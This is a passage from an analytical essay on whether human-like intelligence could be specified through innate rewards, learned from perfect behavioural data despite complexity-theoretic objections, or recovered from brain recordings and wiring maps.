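So a small genome can hold a skill, not only a learner, at least when the compression is 322-fold. The brain would need far more compression than that. The compressed skill was also narrow. When Shuvaev and colleagues used the digit genome to start a network on pictures of clothing, the network learned somewhat more slowly than one that started from scratch. In a harder test with colour photographs, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. However, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that heavily compressed networks solved two standard tasks more efficiently than networks trained directly, so tight compression need not reduce performance.

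A better argument for specifying a learner is that adults do things their ancestors never did. People have had cars for little more than a century, far too short a time for an innate ability to drive to evolve. Marblestone told Patel that he would be ashamed if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's ideas badly, though humans evolved long before LeCun or podcasts existed. Even if the shame response is innate, people have to learn to recognize the people and situations that trigger it.

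The size of the genome is still useful to someone who wants to specify the learner, because it limits the innate part of the specification to 6.1 billion bits, provided that a cell is there to carry out the instructions. Patel suggested that the innate part could plausibly fit within this limit if much of what evolution found was reward functions, since a programmer can write one in a line of code and a thousand of them take up little space. Marblestone agreed that reward functions could be compact but could not say how much of the genome they occupy.

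### What body, upbringing and culture add

The specification is so short partly because it leaves out most of what makes an adult. The genome needs a living cell to express it, and a child needs a body and people to raise her. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) points out that developmental noise and environmental influences cause variation that nobody could predict from the genome alone.

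Speech gives a rough idea of how much upbringing can contribute. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites an estimate that speech carries about 39 bits a second across many languages. If a child hears three hours of it a day for eighteen years, that comes to 2.8 billion bits, nearly half the capacity of the genome, not counting what she sees or does. Some of what she hears took generations to discover. Patel mentioned the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on foods such as a bean that is poisonous unless the cook exactly follows a long series of steps that no child could safely work out for herself.

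The environment is part of the objective, and a human child's environment is mostly other humans, with their tacit knowledge. A machine with a child's reward signals but nobody to talk to would not learn Japanese or how to greet a stranger. This is a serious objection to the claim that a compact starting point is enough.

However, an engineer can use an upbringing without describing it. She could place the machine among people, much as Collins imagined a family raising one, and let them supply what she cannot write down. She would probably also have to give it something like a human body, because signals such as hunger and pain come from the body. This process specifies a range of possible people rather than a particular person, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. That is arguably a better target than a recording of one brain for someone who wants human-like intelligence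 in general.

### Whether a single reward is enough

Marblestone and Byrnes think the training signals have to be specific. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued instead that maximising a simple reward in a rich environment could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that seeks only food has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. On this view, an engineer would not need a separate objective for perception, memory or social skill, because each helps the agent get its reward.

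Marblestone replies, in effect, that the ultimate reward arrives too late. An animal that learned only from whether it survived and reproduced would usually die before it learned anything. This objection is about the speed of learning, so it wouldn't apply to an agent with unlimited lives.

For human-like intelligence there is a more basic problem. One can think of natural selection as rewarding animals for leaving descendants, and it has produced squirrels and octopuses as well as people. A simple reward in a rich world is compatible with many kinds of mind. Byrnes separates the drives that any general intelligence may need, such as curiosity, from those that make a typical human, such as the social instincts. He observes that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the social instincts and yet understand the world perfectly well. So a machine could reach human-level performance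 without those instincts, but it would not be much like most people. (Whether a machine that had them would also have good values is a separate question.)

David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that there are also tasks that no reward can express if it depends only on the present situation and action. To see why, suppose the coffee drinker wants the same drink morning and evening and doesn't care whether it is coffee or tea. Let *x* be the extra reward for choosing coffee over tea in the morning, and *y* the extra reward in the evening.

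| Morning | Evening | Reward compared with tea all day | Acceptable to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | 0 | Yes |
| Coffee | Coffee | *x* + *y* | Yes |
| Coffee | Tea | *x* | No |
| Tea | Coffee | *y* | No |

Tea all day scores higher than both mixed days only if *x* and *y* are negative. But then coffee all day scores lower than either mixed day, so no choice of *x* and *y* works. The solution is the same as for conversations that depend on their past: include a record of what she drank in the morning in the evening situation, and reward choosing the same drink again.

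Inconsistent preferences create a different limit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, sets out conditions that preferences must meet before any reward can represent them. One is that they aren't circular. If someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee, no reward can represent those preferences, because coffee would need a higher reward than itself. People do sometimes choose in circles, but a system trained with log loss can still learn how often such a person chooses each drink from each pair. The limit also doesn't prevent a learner that started with consistent innate rewards from ending up with inconsistent preferences, as people may have done.

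### Learners that choose their own goals

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman argues that people make up their own objectives, and he gives examples of pursuits with no obvious purpose. One man visited 46,495 pubs to set a record. Gershman also describes experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. When an adult told the children to fetch a pencil from the wall, most took one within easy reach. When the adult suggested playing a game to get a pencil, they preferred pencils they had to jump for.

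His formal proposal starts from the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. Normally somebody else supplies the reward. Gershman lets the agent pick a goal state, and the reward is 1 when it reaches that state and 0 otherwise. The value *V* of a goal is the total reward the agent can expect from pursuing it, with later rewards counting for less. The agent doesn't know *V*, but it has an estimate, *V̂*, which it corrects using its prediction errors:

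error = reward + *γ* × (estimated value of the next state) − (estimated value of this state),

where *γ*, a number below 1, discounts the future. Above this sits a second problem, in which the actions are choices of goal. Gershman calls the quantity that the agent maximises there a subjective function, because it depends on the agent's own state. The one he proposes is the expected sum of all future prediction errors, discounted in the same way. When one adds them up, each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except

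*U* = *V* − *V̂*.

The agent is therefore drawn to goals on which it will do better than it currently expects. Take a climber choosing between three routes, with made-up numbers:

| Route | True value *V* | Her estimate *V̂* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One she has mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One she could learn | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One far beyond her | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

If she maximised value, she would climb the first route for ever. Maximising *U* instead, she would climb the second until her estimate caught up, and then try something new. This fits the findings that people prefer tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard and soon get used to good fortune.

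Expecting to be pleasantly surprised is odd, though, because a climber who can tell that she will beat her own estimate has a reason to raise it, and then *U* disappears. Gershman deals with this by holding the estimate fixed, or letting it change only slowly, while the agent works out its errors. He says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. The evidence from children and record-breakers is also consistent with simpler theories, such as a taste for novelty, so it is stronger evidence for the claim that people invent goals than for this formula.

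But the formula stays the same even when the goals change. Gershman accepts that his two-level problem can be rewritten as an ordinary single-level one by treating the agent's internal state as part of the situation, as in the example of the matching drinks. He defends the two-level version because it is easier to compute and closer to human psychology. So *Subjective functions* gives good reasons to doubt that a short list of external rewards describes people, but it doesn't show that no single outer objective could. Byrnes similarly distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which arise from those drives together with what a person has learned.

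Gershman himself raises the harder example of having a child, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding. A fixed process could produce even that change, if it follows from the parent's earlier state and what happens to her.

Even a fixed learning process has to be the right one. *U* alone would not make a machine choose human goals, since a machine could make more progress than expected at almost anything. Gershman's model also takes the set of possible goal states as given, but people add to that set. In 2016, for example, 4,000 people on a Bulgarian beach formed the largest human DNA helix, a goal nobody could have had before scientists worked out the structure of DNA. A machine would have to learn the concept before it could choose such a goal, so its goals can't be more human-like than its understanding of the world.

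## Is learning human cognition from perfect data computationally feasible?

Solomonoff's method of prediction requires unlimited computation, but a real learner has to find a good model in a reasonable number of steps. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that no learner can do this for human cognition, even with perfect data. They present a mathematical proof that the task is "intractable" and conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

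### An engineer with perfect data

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution of human behaviour, and each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves as people do must exist. They also assume that the distribution is fixed, which Landgrebe and Smith deny.

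They call her task AI-by-Learning. She receives a number *K* and a way of drawing examples from the distribution *D*. She must find a program at most *K* bits long for an algorithm *A* that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*),

where *s* is a situation drawn at random from *D*. The left side is the probability that the algorithm's response is one that a person might give in that situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of hitting on such a response by choosing blindly. Her method doesn't have to work every time, only with probability at least *δ*(*n*).

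Suppose that in one of the situations someone is offered a coffee, and only eight replies are possible, two of which a person might give.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Length of a situation's description, in bits | 20 |
| *B* | All possible behaviours; \|*B*\| is their number | 8 replies |
| *B*ₛ | Behaviours a person might show in situation *s* | "Yes, please" and "No, thanks" |
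| *A*(*s*) | The algorithm's response to *s* | One of the 8 replies |
| *K* | Greatest permitted length of the program, in bits | 10,000 |
| *ε*(*n*) | Required margin above chance | 1/*n*² = 0.0025 |
| *δ*(*n*) | Required probability that the method succeeds | 1/*n* = 0.05 |

If two of the eight possible replies suit each situation, choosing at random works 25% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to be right 25.25% of the time, and her method only has to produce such a program in one run out of 20. The 0.25-point margin over chance and the 1-in-20 success rate can both shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Her program also doesn't have to match how often the coffee drinker says yes, whereas a system trained with log loss would.

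The limit *K* stops her from listing the answers. There are about a million 20-bit situations, so a full table of three-bit replies would take about three million bits. A program of 10,000 bits can't hold that table, so it has to exploit some pattern.

### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² for an input of size *n*. A method that takes *n*² steps needs 400 for *n* = 20 and 10,000 for *n* = 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a million for *n* = 20, but for *n* = 100 it would take about 40 trillion years on a computer doing a billion steps a second.

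Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes, such as a timetable showing that a school can avoid clashes. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a belief known as P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof relies on a slightly stronger version that also covers methods using random choices. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, still describes P versus NP as a conjecture.

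An intractable problem can still have many easy cases, and a computer may solve small cases by brute force. Van Rooij and colleagues agree about small cases but think human situations are large. ScienceBlog quotes van Rooij's example of a conversation, in which a person may need to recall something from fifteen minutes ago, a year ago or half a lifetime ago.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mainly concern fully general solutions as problems grow. Encryption, for example, relies on certain problems being hard at the sizes people actually use. But NP-hardness only concerns a problem's worst cases, so it isn't enough for encryption, which needs typical cases to be hard.

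### Telling a perfect program from a coin toss

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is now a string of *n* bits with a yes-or-no answer, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true:

1. Some fast program of at most *k* bits gets every answer right.
2. No program of at most *k* bits does noticeably better than a coin toss, however long it runs.

The problem is to tell which case holds. For *n* = 100, the advantage over a coin toss in the second case could be as small as 10⁻¹⁹. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different. This settled a question that had been open for three decades.

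Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She can use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, with *K* = *k*. There are only two behaviours, so chance is 50%. She runs the method a hundred times and tests each resulting program on four million fresh examples, which are enough to distinguish 50.25% accuracy from 50%. If a perfect program exists, the margins from the table give a 99.4% probability that at least one of the hundred programs is right 50.25% of the time. If no short program beats chance, all hundred will fail the test.

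So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. If NP problems cannot all be solved quickly, Ingenia has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

The limit on the program's length matters more than the thought experiment suggests. In Hirahara's version, the perfect program always computes a simple kind of rule, which adds up certain digits of the input and checks whether the total is odd. Hirahara points out that finding a rule that fits the examples is easy, because a learner can treat them as simultaneous equations. Deciding whether a very short program can express the rule is hard. But any such rule can be written in about *n* bits, using one bit per digit to record whether that digit counts. The hard cases must therefore have a *K* below about *n*, so the program has to be shorter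 than the description of a single situation.

Engineers are usually in the opposite position. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to write down, while a conversation of 100,000 words takes about five million. (If a situation included everything a person had ever seen, *n* could exceed *K* again.)

Hirahara notes that, under the assumptions behind cryptography, no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program can compute, even if the learner's own program can be much longer. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that the standard kinds of proof for deriving this from NP-hardness would have consequences most researchers consider implausible. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) avoids that obstacle for the related question of how much more data a learner needs if it also has to be fast.

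### Human behaviour is only one distribution

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that *D* changes its meaning partway through the argument. It is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples. The proof uses examples that have nothing to do with people, and a method that works on human behaviour might fail on those. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, which is roughly what computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

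Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human cognition" with "image recognition in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to sort ImageNet's photographs, which machines have done since 2012. It would even show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its type are NP-hard in general. Some puzzles of that type have a structure that makes them easy, such as those where each condition involves only two unknowns.

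The coffee example shows how much structure can matter. If "Yes, please" is an acceptable reply in 30% of situations, a program that always says it beats the required 25.25%. Some program that always does the same thing will pass whenever one behaviour is acceptable in noticeably more situations than the average behaviour. Human behaviour is surely like this, since staying quiet is acceptable far more often than singing. The hard cases in the proof have no such widely acceptable behaviour, because if they did, it would be immediately clear that some short program beats chance.

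Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as Ingenia's, because real engineers have worse data and a higher standard to meet. Guerzhoy replies that Ingenia's task is easier in those ways but may be harder in another, because her method must work for arbitrary distributions. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is the most recent restatement of the theorem. In it, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The main text does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection, although its wording is a little more cautious than the preprint's. The preprint says that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way, while the published article says that the systems "cannot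 realistically" do so in any reliable "domain-general" way, meaning across many different kinds of situation.

The preprint's closest response to the ImageNet example is a footnote, which says that AI systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks but not in general. The distinction is reasonable, but the proof does not use it. Perfect-vs-Chance has two possible answers and does not require the situations to come from many domains. Human cognition may well be harder to learn than photograph labelling, but widening the range of situations does not make that range arbitrary.

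Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers cannot succeed by modelling perception, language and other abilities one at a time, because combining the models in a feasible amount of time would solve the intractable problem. But this argument assumes that the theorem applies to human cognition, so it fails as a reply to Guerzhoy too.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy describes three barriers to repairing the proof, though he does not claim that it is beyond repair. One is defining "human-like". Proving that the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn would first require characterising it mathematically. For example, any distribution of human chess moves has to reflect the rules of chess. This is a problem for the critic of learning, because nobody can give a precise account of human behaviour. A critic could try to show that human behaviour is close enough to arbitrary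 for the proof to work. Guerzhoy would find such a result very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not provide one.

Another approach is to look for some part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. With pen and paper, a person can follow very complicated procedures, including ones designed to be impossible to reverse. For instance, she could encrypt a message with a one-time pad by adding a secret random digit to each digit of the message, and nobody could predict the result without seeing the pad. Guerzhoy replies that anyone can make data unlearnable by leaving out the right part, so a critic would have to show that the unlearnable part is interesting in itself. He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may use only algorithms close to known ones, and learning these would probably be tractable if the training data included code for them.

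He adds that recording the intermediate steps may make learning easier. Suppose a person scrambles a string of 100 binary digits in fifty steps. At each step she uses a different rule to replace every digit according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. A learner that sees only the first and last strings has to work out all fifty rules at once, while one that sees every step can learn each rule separately. Each rule is a table with just eight entries, which the learner can usually fill in from a few runs.

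This matters for the argument that a complete recording of brain activity would be enough. Ingenia has only situations and behaviours, whereas a recording also contains the brain activity between them. It would even contain the one-time pad, since the person had to look at it. Learning from a recording could therefore be feasible even if learning from behaviour alone were not.

However, Adolfi and van Rooij, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that finding a circuit sufficient to produce a given behaviour is computationally hard even for a researcher who has a complete map of a network and can observe and disturb every part of it. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, similarly suggests that complexity may limit attempts to link brain measurements to behaviour. These are obstacles to explaining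 a brain. They are weaker evidence that nobody could train a model to predict the whole recording, because such a model does not have to isolate the circuit behind each behaviour.

The last barrier is inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Guerzhoy cites, show why a learner needs one. Two binary digits make four possible inputs, so there are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for them. Once a learner knows the answers for three inputs, two rules are left, and they disagree about the fourth. Averaged over all 16 rules, every learner therefore does exactly as well as a coin toss on the input it hasn't seen, no matter how powerful its computer is. It can do better only if some rules are more likely than others and its bias favours the likely ones.

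The Ingenia Theorem covers a less hopeless case, where a short program behaves correctly. Given unlimited computation, Solomonoff induction's bias towards short programs would be enough to learn the correct behaviour. The theorem implies that no fast method has a bias that works for every distribution of this kind, but Ingenia only needs one that works for people.

Suitable biases have made a large difference before. Convolutional networks, which first did well on ImageNet, apply the same small detectors to every part of an image. This suits photographs because a cat's ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find an equivalent bias for human cognition, but no one has proved that it cannot exist. Children probably have something like it, since they learn to behave like the people around them after a single upbringing. So even someone with perfect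 data on what humans do has a reason to specify how they learn.

### What the theorem implies about actual machines

Engineers finish training their systems in months, so their methods must either be fast or stop early. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the resulting systems do not meet even the theorem's low standard and are wrong in exponentially many situations. This does not follow, because a fast method that fails on some distributions may succeed on the distribution of human behavior.

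The low standard also makes the conclusion hard to believe. Nearly all strings of characters are gibberish, so picking one at random would almost never produce a suitable reply to a typed question. Language models often produce suitable replies, and interrogators have mistaken some models for people. If the theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows, as a defender could argue, then success at one size does not refute it, but the theorem also cannot show that a system fails at its present size.

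Van Rooij and colleagues argue more convincingly against the claim that human-like AI is inevitable. Perfect data and a free choice of method do not guarantee success, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved the claim. But they go too far in requiring anyone who makes the claim to prove mathematically that they have a tractable procedure. People predict the success of engineering projects on much weaker evidence, and are often right.

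In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced human minds. If producing them is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or human beings exist because of an exponentially unlikely event. Guerzhoy would rather doubt P ≠ NP than believe in such an event. His earlier objection supports a simpler explanation, which is that the problem could be intractable in general even though the case that produced human minds was not one of the hard ones.

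The argument is stronger against the broad claim that making human-like minds is infeasible by any method than against the claim about learning from examples. This is because Ingenia has to find a program that behaves like a person, whereas evolution had no set of human behaviours to match and could produce other kinds of minds, as it mostly did.

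## Does a record of activity determine the system that produced it?

With unlimited computation, a learner could find every program that fits a record of what a person did. But very different programs may fit the record equally well and disagree about situations outside it, which philosophers call underdetermination. The argument that a complete recording would specify a person therefore needs some way to choose among these programs.

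### Experiments on a closed box

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the machine is a box with a finite number of internal states. The experimenter gives it an input and sees an output, and the box moves to a new state that depends only on its old state and the input. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a longer experiment. For example, if the experiment lasted a thousand steps, the other machine could copy the original for a thousand steps, keeping count, and then do something else.

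Keeping count takes extra internal states, so the result changes if the experimenter knows a limit on their number. If two machines have at most *n* states each, and she knows which state each one starts in, then either they will always behave alike or some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs will produce different outputs. If she can restart the box as often as she likes, she can try every sequence of that length and learn everything about how it behaves.

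Identifying a system from its activity may take a very long time. For example, a lock might have a ten-digit code and a "clear" key that starts each attempt by setting a hidden counter to zero. Each correct digit moves the counter up by one, and the lock opens when the counter reaches ten. A wrong digit blocks the lock until someone presses "clear" again. The lock has only twelve internal states, which are the eleven counter positions and the blocked state. But there are ten billion possible codes, so a record of a million different failed attempts rules out only 0.01% of them. The record also fits a box that never opens. Someone who knows that the lock has at most twelve states knows that the code has at most ten digits, so she could in principle try every code. At one attempt a second, this would take about 317 years. Moore used combination locks to show that such a long search is sometimes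 unavoidable.

Limiting the number of states doesn't help in practice when the system is a brain. If each of a brain's 10¹¹ neurons were either on or off, the brain would have 2^(10¹¹) possible states, a number with about 30 billion digits. A recording of someone's life is also less informative than one of Moore's experiments, because nobody chose the inputs in order to learn from them and nobody can restart the person.

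Turing's programme on the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another, resembles the lock. At two seconds a reply, trying every input would take more than 600 million years. Turing used the programme to argue that failing to find laws of human behaviour is no evidence that there are none, since people could apparently watch such a machine for a thousand years without learning to predict it. But the same example suggests that it would be hard to recover those laws from a person's replies alone.

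In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. Their machine stores the list. After each remark from the interrogator, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and copies out the next line. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any hour-long Turing test.

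Nobody could build this machine, because even if each character left only two sensible options for the next, there would be about 10³⁰¹ sensible thousand-character conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. If he is right, a loss function that scores only conversation cannot specify intelligence by itself, because the table could score as well as a person. A limit on program length, like the one in the Ingenia Theorem, would exclude the table. A loss that scores the system's internal activity would also exclude it, because searching a list is a very different process from what happens in a brain.

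### What a view of the inside adds

Suppose the record of the lock also includes the position of the hidden counter, and someone tries a million random codes. About 100,000 will have the first digit right, about 10,000 the first two, and only about one the first six. The record then reveals roughly the first six digits, leaving about 10,000 possible codes. Without the counter, the same attempts left nearly ten billion. Guerzhoy saw a similar advantage in recording the intermediate steps of a calculation.

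The last four digits remain unknown because even a complete record of activity contains only the activity that occurred, and the counter never got far enough to test them.

An experimenter who can choose what to type does much better. She tries digits in the first position until the counter moves, then does the same for each later position, which takes at most 550 digit presses. If she can also set the counter by hand, she can put it at nine and test the last digit directly, which brings the maximum down to 100. A drawing of the lock's wiring might give her the code without any presses, if she knows what each part does.

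Neuroscientists have counterparts to all of these methods.

| Method | In the lock | In a brain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording behaviour | Codes that failed | What the person did | Her inner workings, and what she would do in other situations |
| Recording activity | Digits that the counter reached | How cells responded in recorded situations | Which cells caused which responses, and any mechanism that stayed idle |
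| Stimulation | Each digit, tested directly | How strongly one cell affects others | Combinations of cells that nobody stimulated |
| Wiring map | The whole code, if the parts are understood | Routes between cells, including idle ones | The strength and timing of signals, and signals that travel outside the wiring |

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

A small group of nerve cells in a lobster produces a steady rhythm that moves its stomach muscles. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a version of this circuit with three types of cell that fire in turn. They ran every combination of five or six versions of each cell type and five or six strengths for each of seven connections, a total of 20,250,000 circuits. About 450,000 of these, or 2%, matched the living rhythm on fifteen measures, such as its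 period and the timing of each cell's bursts. The strength of a given connection varied widely among the matching circuits, so no one could have worked out from those fifteen measures alone which circuit produced them.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder accepted a range of values on each measure, so requiring a closer match to the full voltage recording of every cell would leave fewer candidates. It is unclear how much the remaining differences matter. An engineer who wanted the rhythm could use any circuit that produced it under all conditions, but Marder's group later found that crabs with similar rhythms at ordinary temperatures lose them in different ways when the water gets too warm. A recording made at ordinary temperatures would not show those differences, just as a record of the coffee drinker does not show how she would respond to tea.

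### Wiring inferred from activity

If researchers could infer a network's wiring from its activity, they could use a recording to learn about idle mechanisms as well as active ones. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete (2020) tested standard methods for doing this on simulated networks whose wiring they knew and whose cells strongly influenced one another. Even with unlimited data from every cell, the methods tended to find connections between cells that were highly correlated but not connected.

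A small example shows how this can happen with perfect data. Cell A drives cells B and C, which are not connected to each other, and each of them responds with the square of A's activity. Leaving delays aside, the record looks like this:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

A researcher assumes that cells affect one another in proportion to their activity. She looks for the weights that best predict C from A and B, and finds that a weight of 1 on B and 0 on A fits perfectly. She concludes that B drives C and that A has no direct effect on C. Her model predicts every recorded moment correctly, and more data of the same kind would not correct the model. But if someone silenced B, the model would predict that C falls silent too, while C's actual activity would not change.

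The error comes from a mismatch between how the cells work and how the researcher assumes they work. A learner whose candidate models included the right equations could avoid it. Das and Fiete think some mismatch is inevitable in any model of the real world, which is plausible for brains. They suggest that using an outside signal to suppress activity and push a circuit far from its usual state might reduce the error, because cells whose activity usually rises and falls together may then vary separately.

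### A microprocessor recorded in full

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, without noise.

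They then removed the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The others mattered only to some of the games. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed carry out simple operations and are not specific to that game, though a careless researcher might conclude from these results that they are. Jonas and Kording also looked for correlations, causal relations and shared patterns in the activity. They found some real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but these methods did not reveal how the chip processes information.

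This is strong evidence that a complete recording doesn't automatically lead to an explanation. It is weaker evidence against copying, because a system can meet a learning objective without anyone explaining why it works. The simulation that Jonas and Kording used is a good example of copying. The Visual6502 project had photographed the chip and traced how its transistors connect, and the simulator uses that wiring to run the games. It doesn't use any description of what the chip's parts are for, which is close to von Neumann's idea of using the network itself as the description.

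But the copy depended on a wiring map, not a recording of activity, and it worked because engineers know what a transistor does. Neurons vary much more than transistors, and neuroscientists understand them less well.

### What wiring maps leave out

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it gives the number of synapses, or contact points, between two neurons, but not the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives or the electrical properties of the neurons.

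In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) trained a "student" network to imitate an artificial "teacher" network that stood in for a brain. The student had the same connection strengths as the teacher but had to learn the properties of the individual cells. In a network of 300 cells, for example, a full table of connection strengths has 90,000 entries, while a sensitivity and a threshold for each cell add only 600. Yet these few unknowns often left so much freedom that the student's activity was quite different from the teacher's.

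Recordings from a small subset of the cells removed most of this freedom, and the student could then predict the activity of the unrecorded cells. The number of recordings it needed depended more on how many independent patterns the activity contained than on the size of the network. A student that was not given the wiring could match the recorded cells and still be wrong about the rest.

So wiring and activity together can be far more informative than either alone. But the result overstates how much a real connectome would help. The student was given the true strength of every connection, whereas a connectome supplies only synapse counts. The student's cells also followed the same kind of equations as the teacher's, so the mismatch that worried Das and Fiete was absent.

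Stimulating neurons can reveal influences that do not follow the wiring. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Randi and colleagues on the worm *C. elegans*. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, which gave them measurements for 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they do not touch.

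That finding complicates a plan for doing the same in the fruit fly. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons and therefore nearly 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues proposed using the connectome to choose which to test, which would leave about two million. The plan assumes that neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other, which is often wrong in the worm.

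### How complete the recordings and maps are

Nobody has come close to recording the activity of a complete brain. Zanichelli and colleagues set the standard at recording more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously, in enough detail to separate individual spikes, the brief pulses most neurons use to signal. No recording of any animal had met this standard by late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete recordings of activity | Wiring map |
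|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About half of the neurons, 1.7 times a second | Complete, for several animals |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | More than 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Whole brain imaged, with checking unfinished in 2025 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Most of the brain, but without separating every cell | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord |
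| Mouse | About 70 million | Up to a million neurons, twice a second | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |

Most of these recordings track calcium, which rises in a neuron when it fires. The signal is slow, and in zebrafish it is about a hundred times slower than the fastest neurons. Electrodes can time each spike to the millisecond, but they can record from a few thousand neurons at most. A newer method that images voltage directly has recorded roughly a quarter to a third of a zebrafish larva's brain 200 times a second, but only in one fish.

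The recordings are also short. In every species, the longest cover at most about a hundredth of the animal's life, and the animal's head is usually fixed in place. So the record leaves out most of what the animal can do, including nearly everything it does when free to move.

Wiring maps are likely to improve faster than recordings of brain activity. Researchers can slice and image a dead brain for as long as they need, while recording every cell of a living mammal's brain runs into severe physical limits. A complete wiring map of a human brain may therefore arrive long before a complete recording, which favours whole brain emulation over training a network on recorded activity alone. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

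Mapping a brain's synaptic connections destroys the brain, so anyone who wants both the map and a record of activity from one animal has to record the activity first. Few groups have done this. Combining data from different animals is a poor substitute, because as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even between two worms of the same age and sex.

### Flies in simulated bodies

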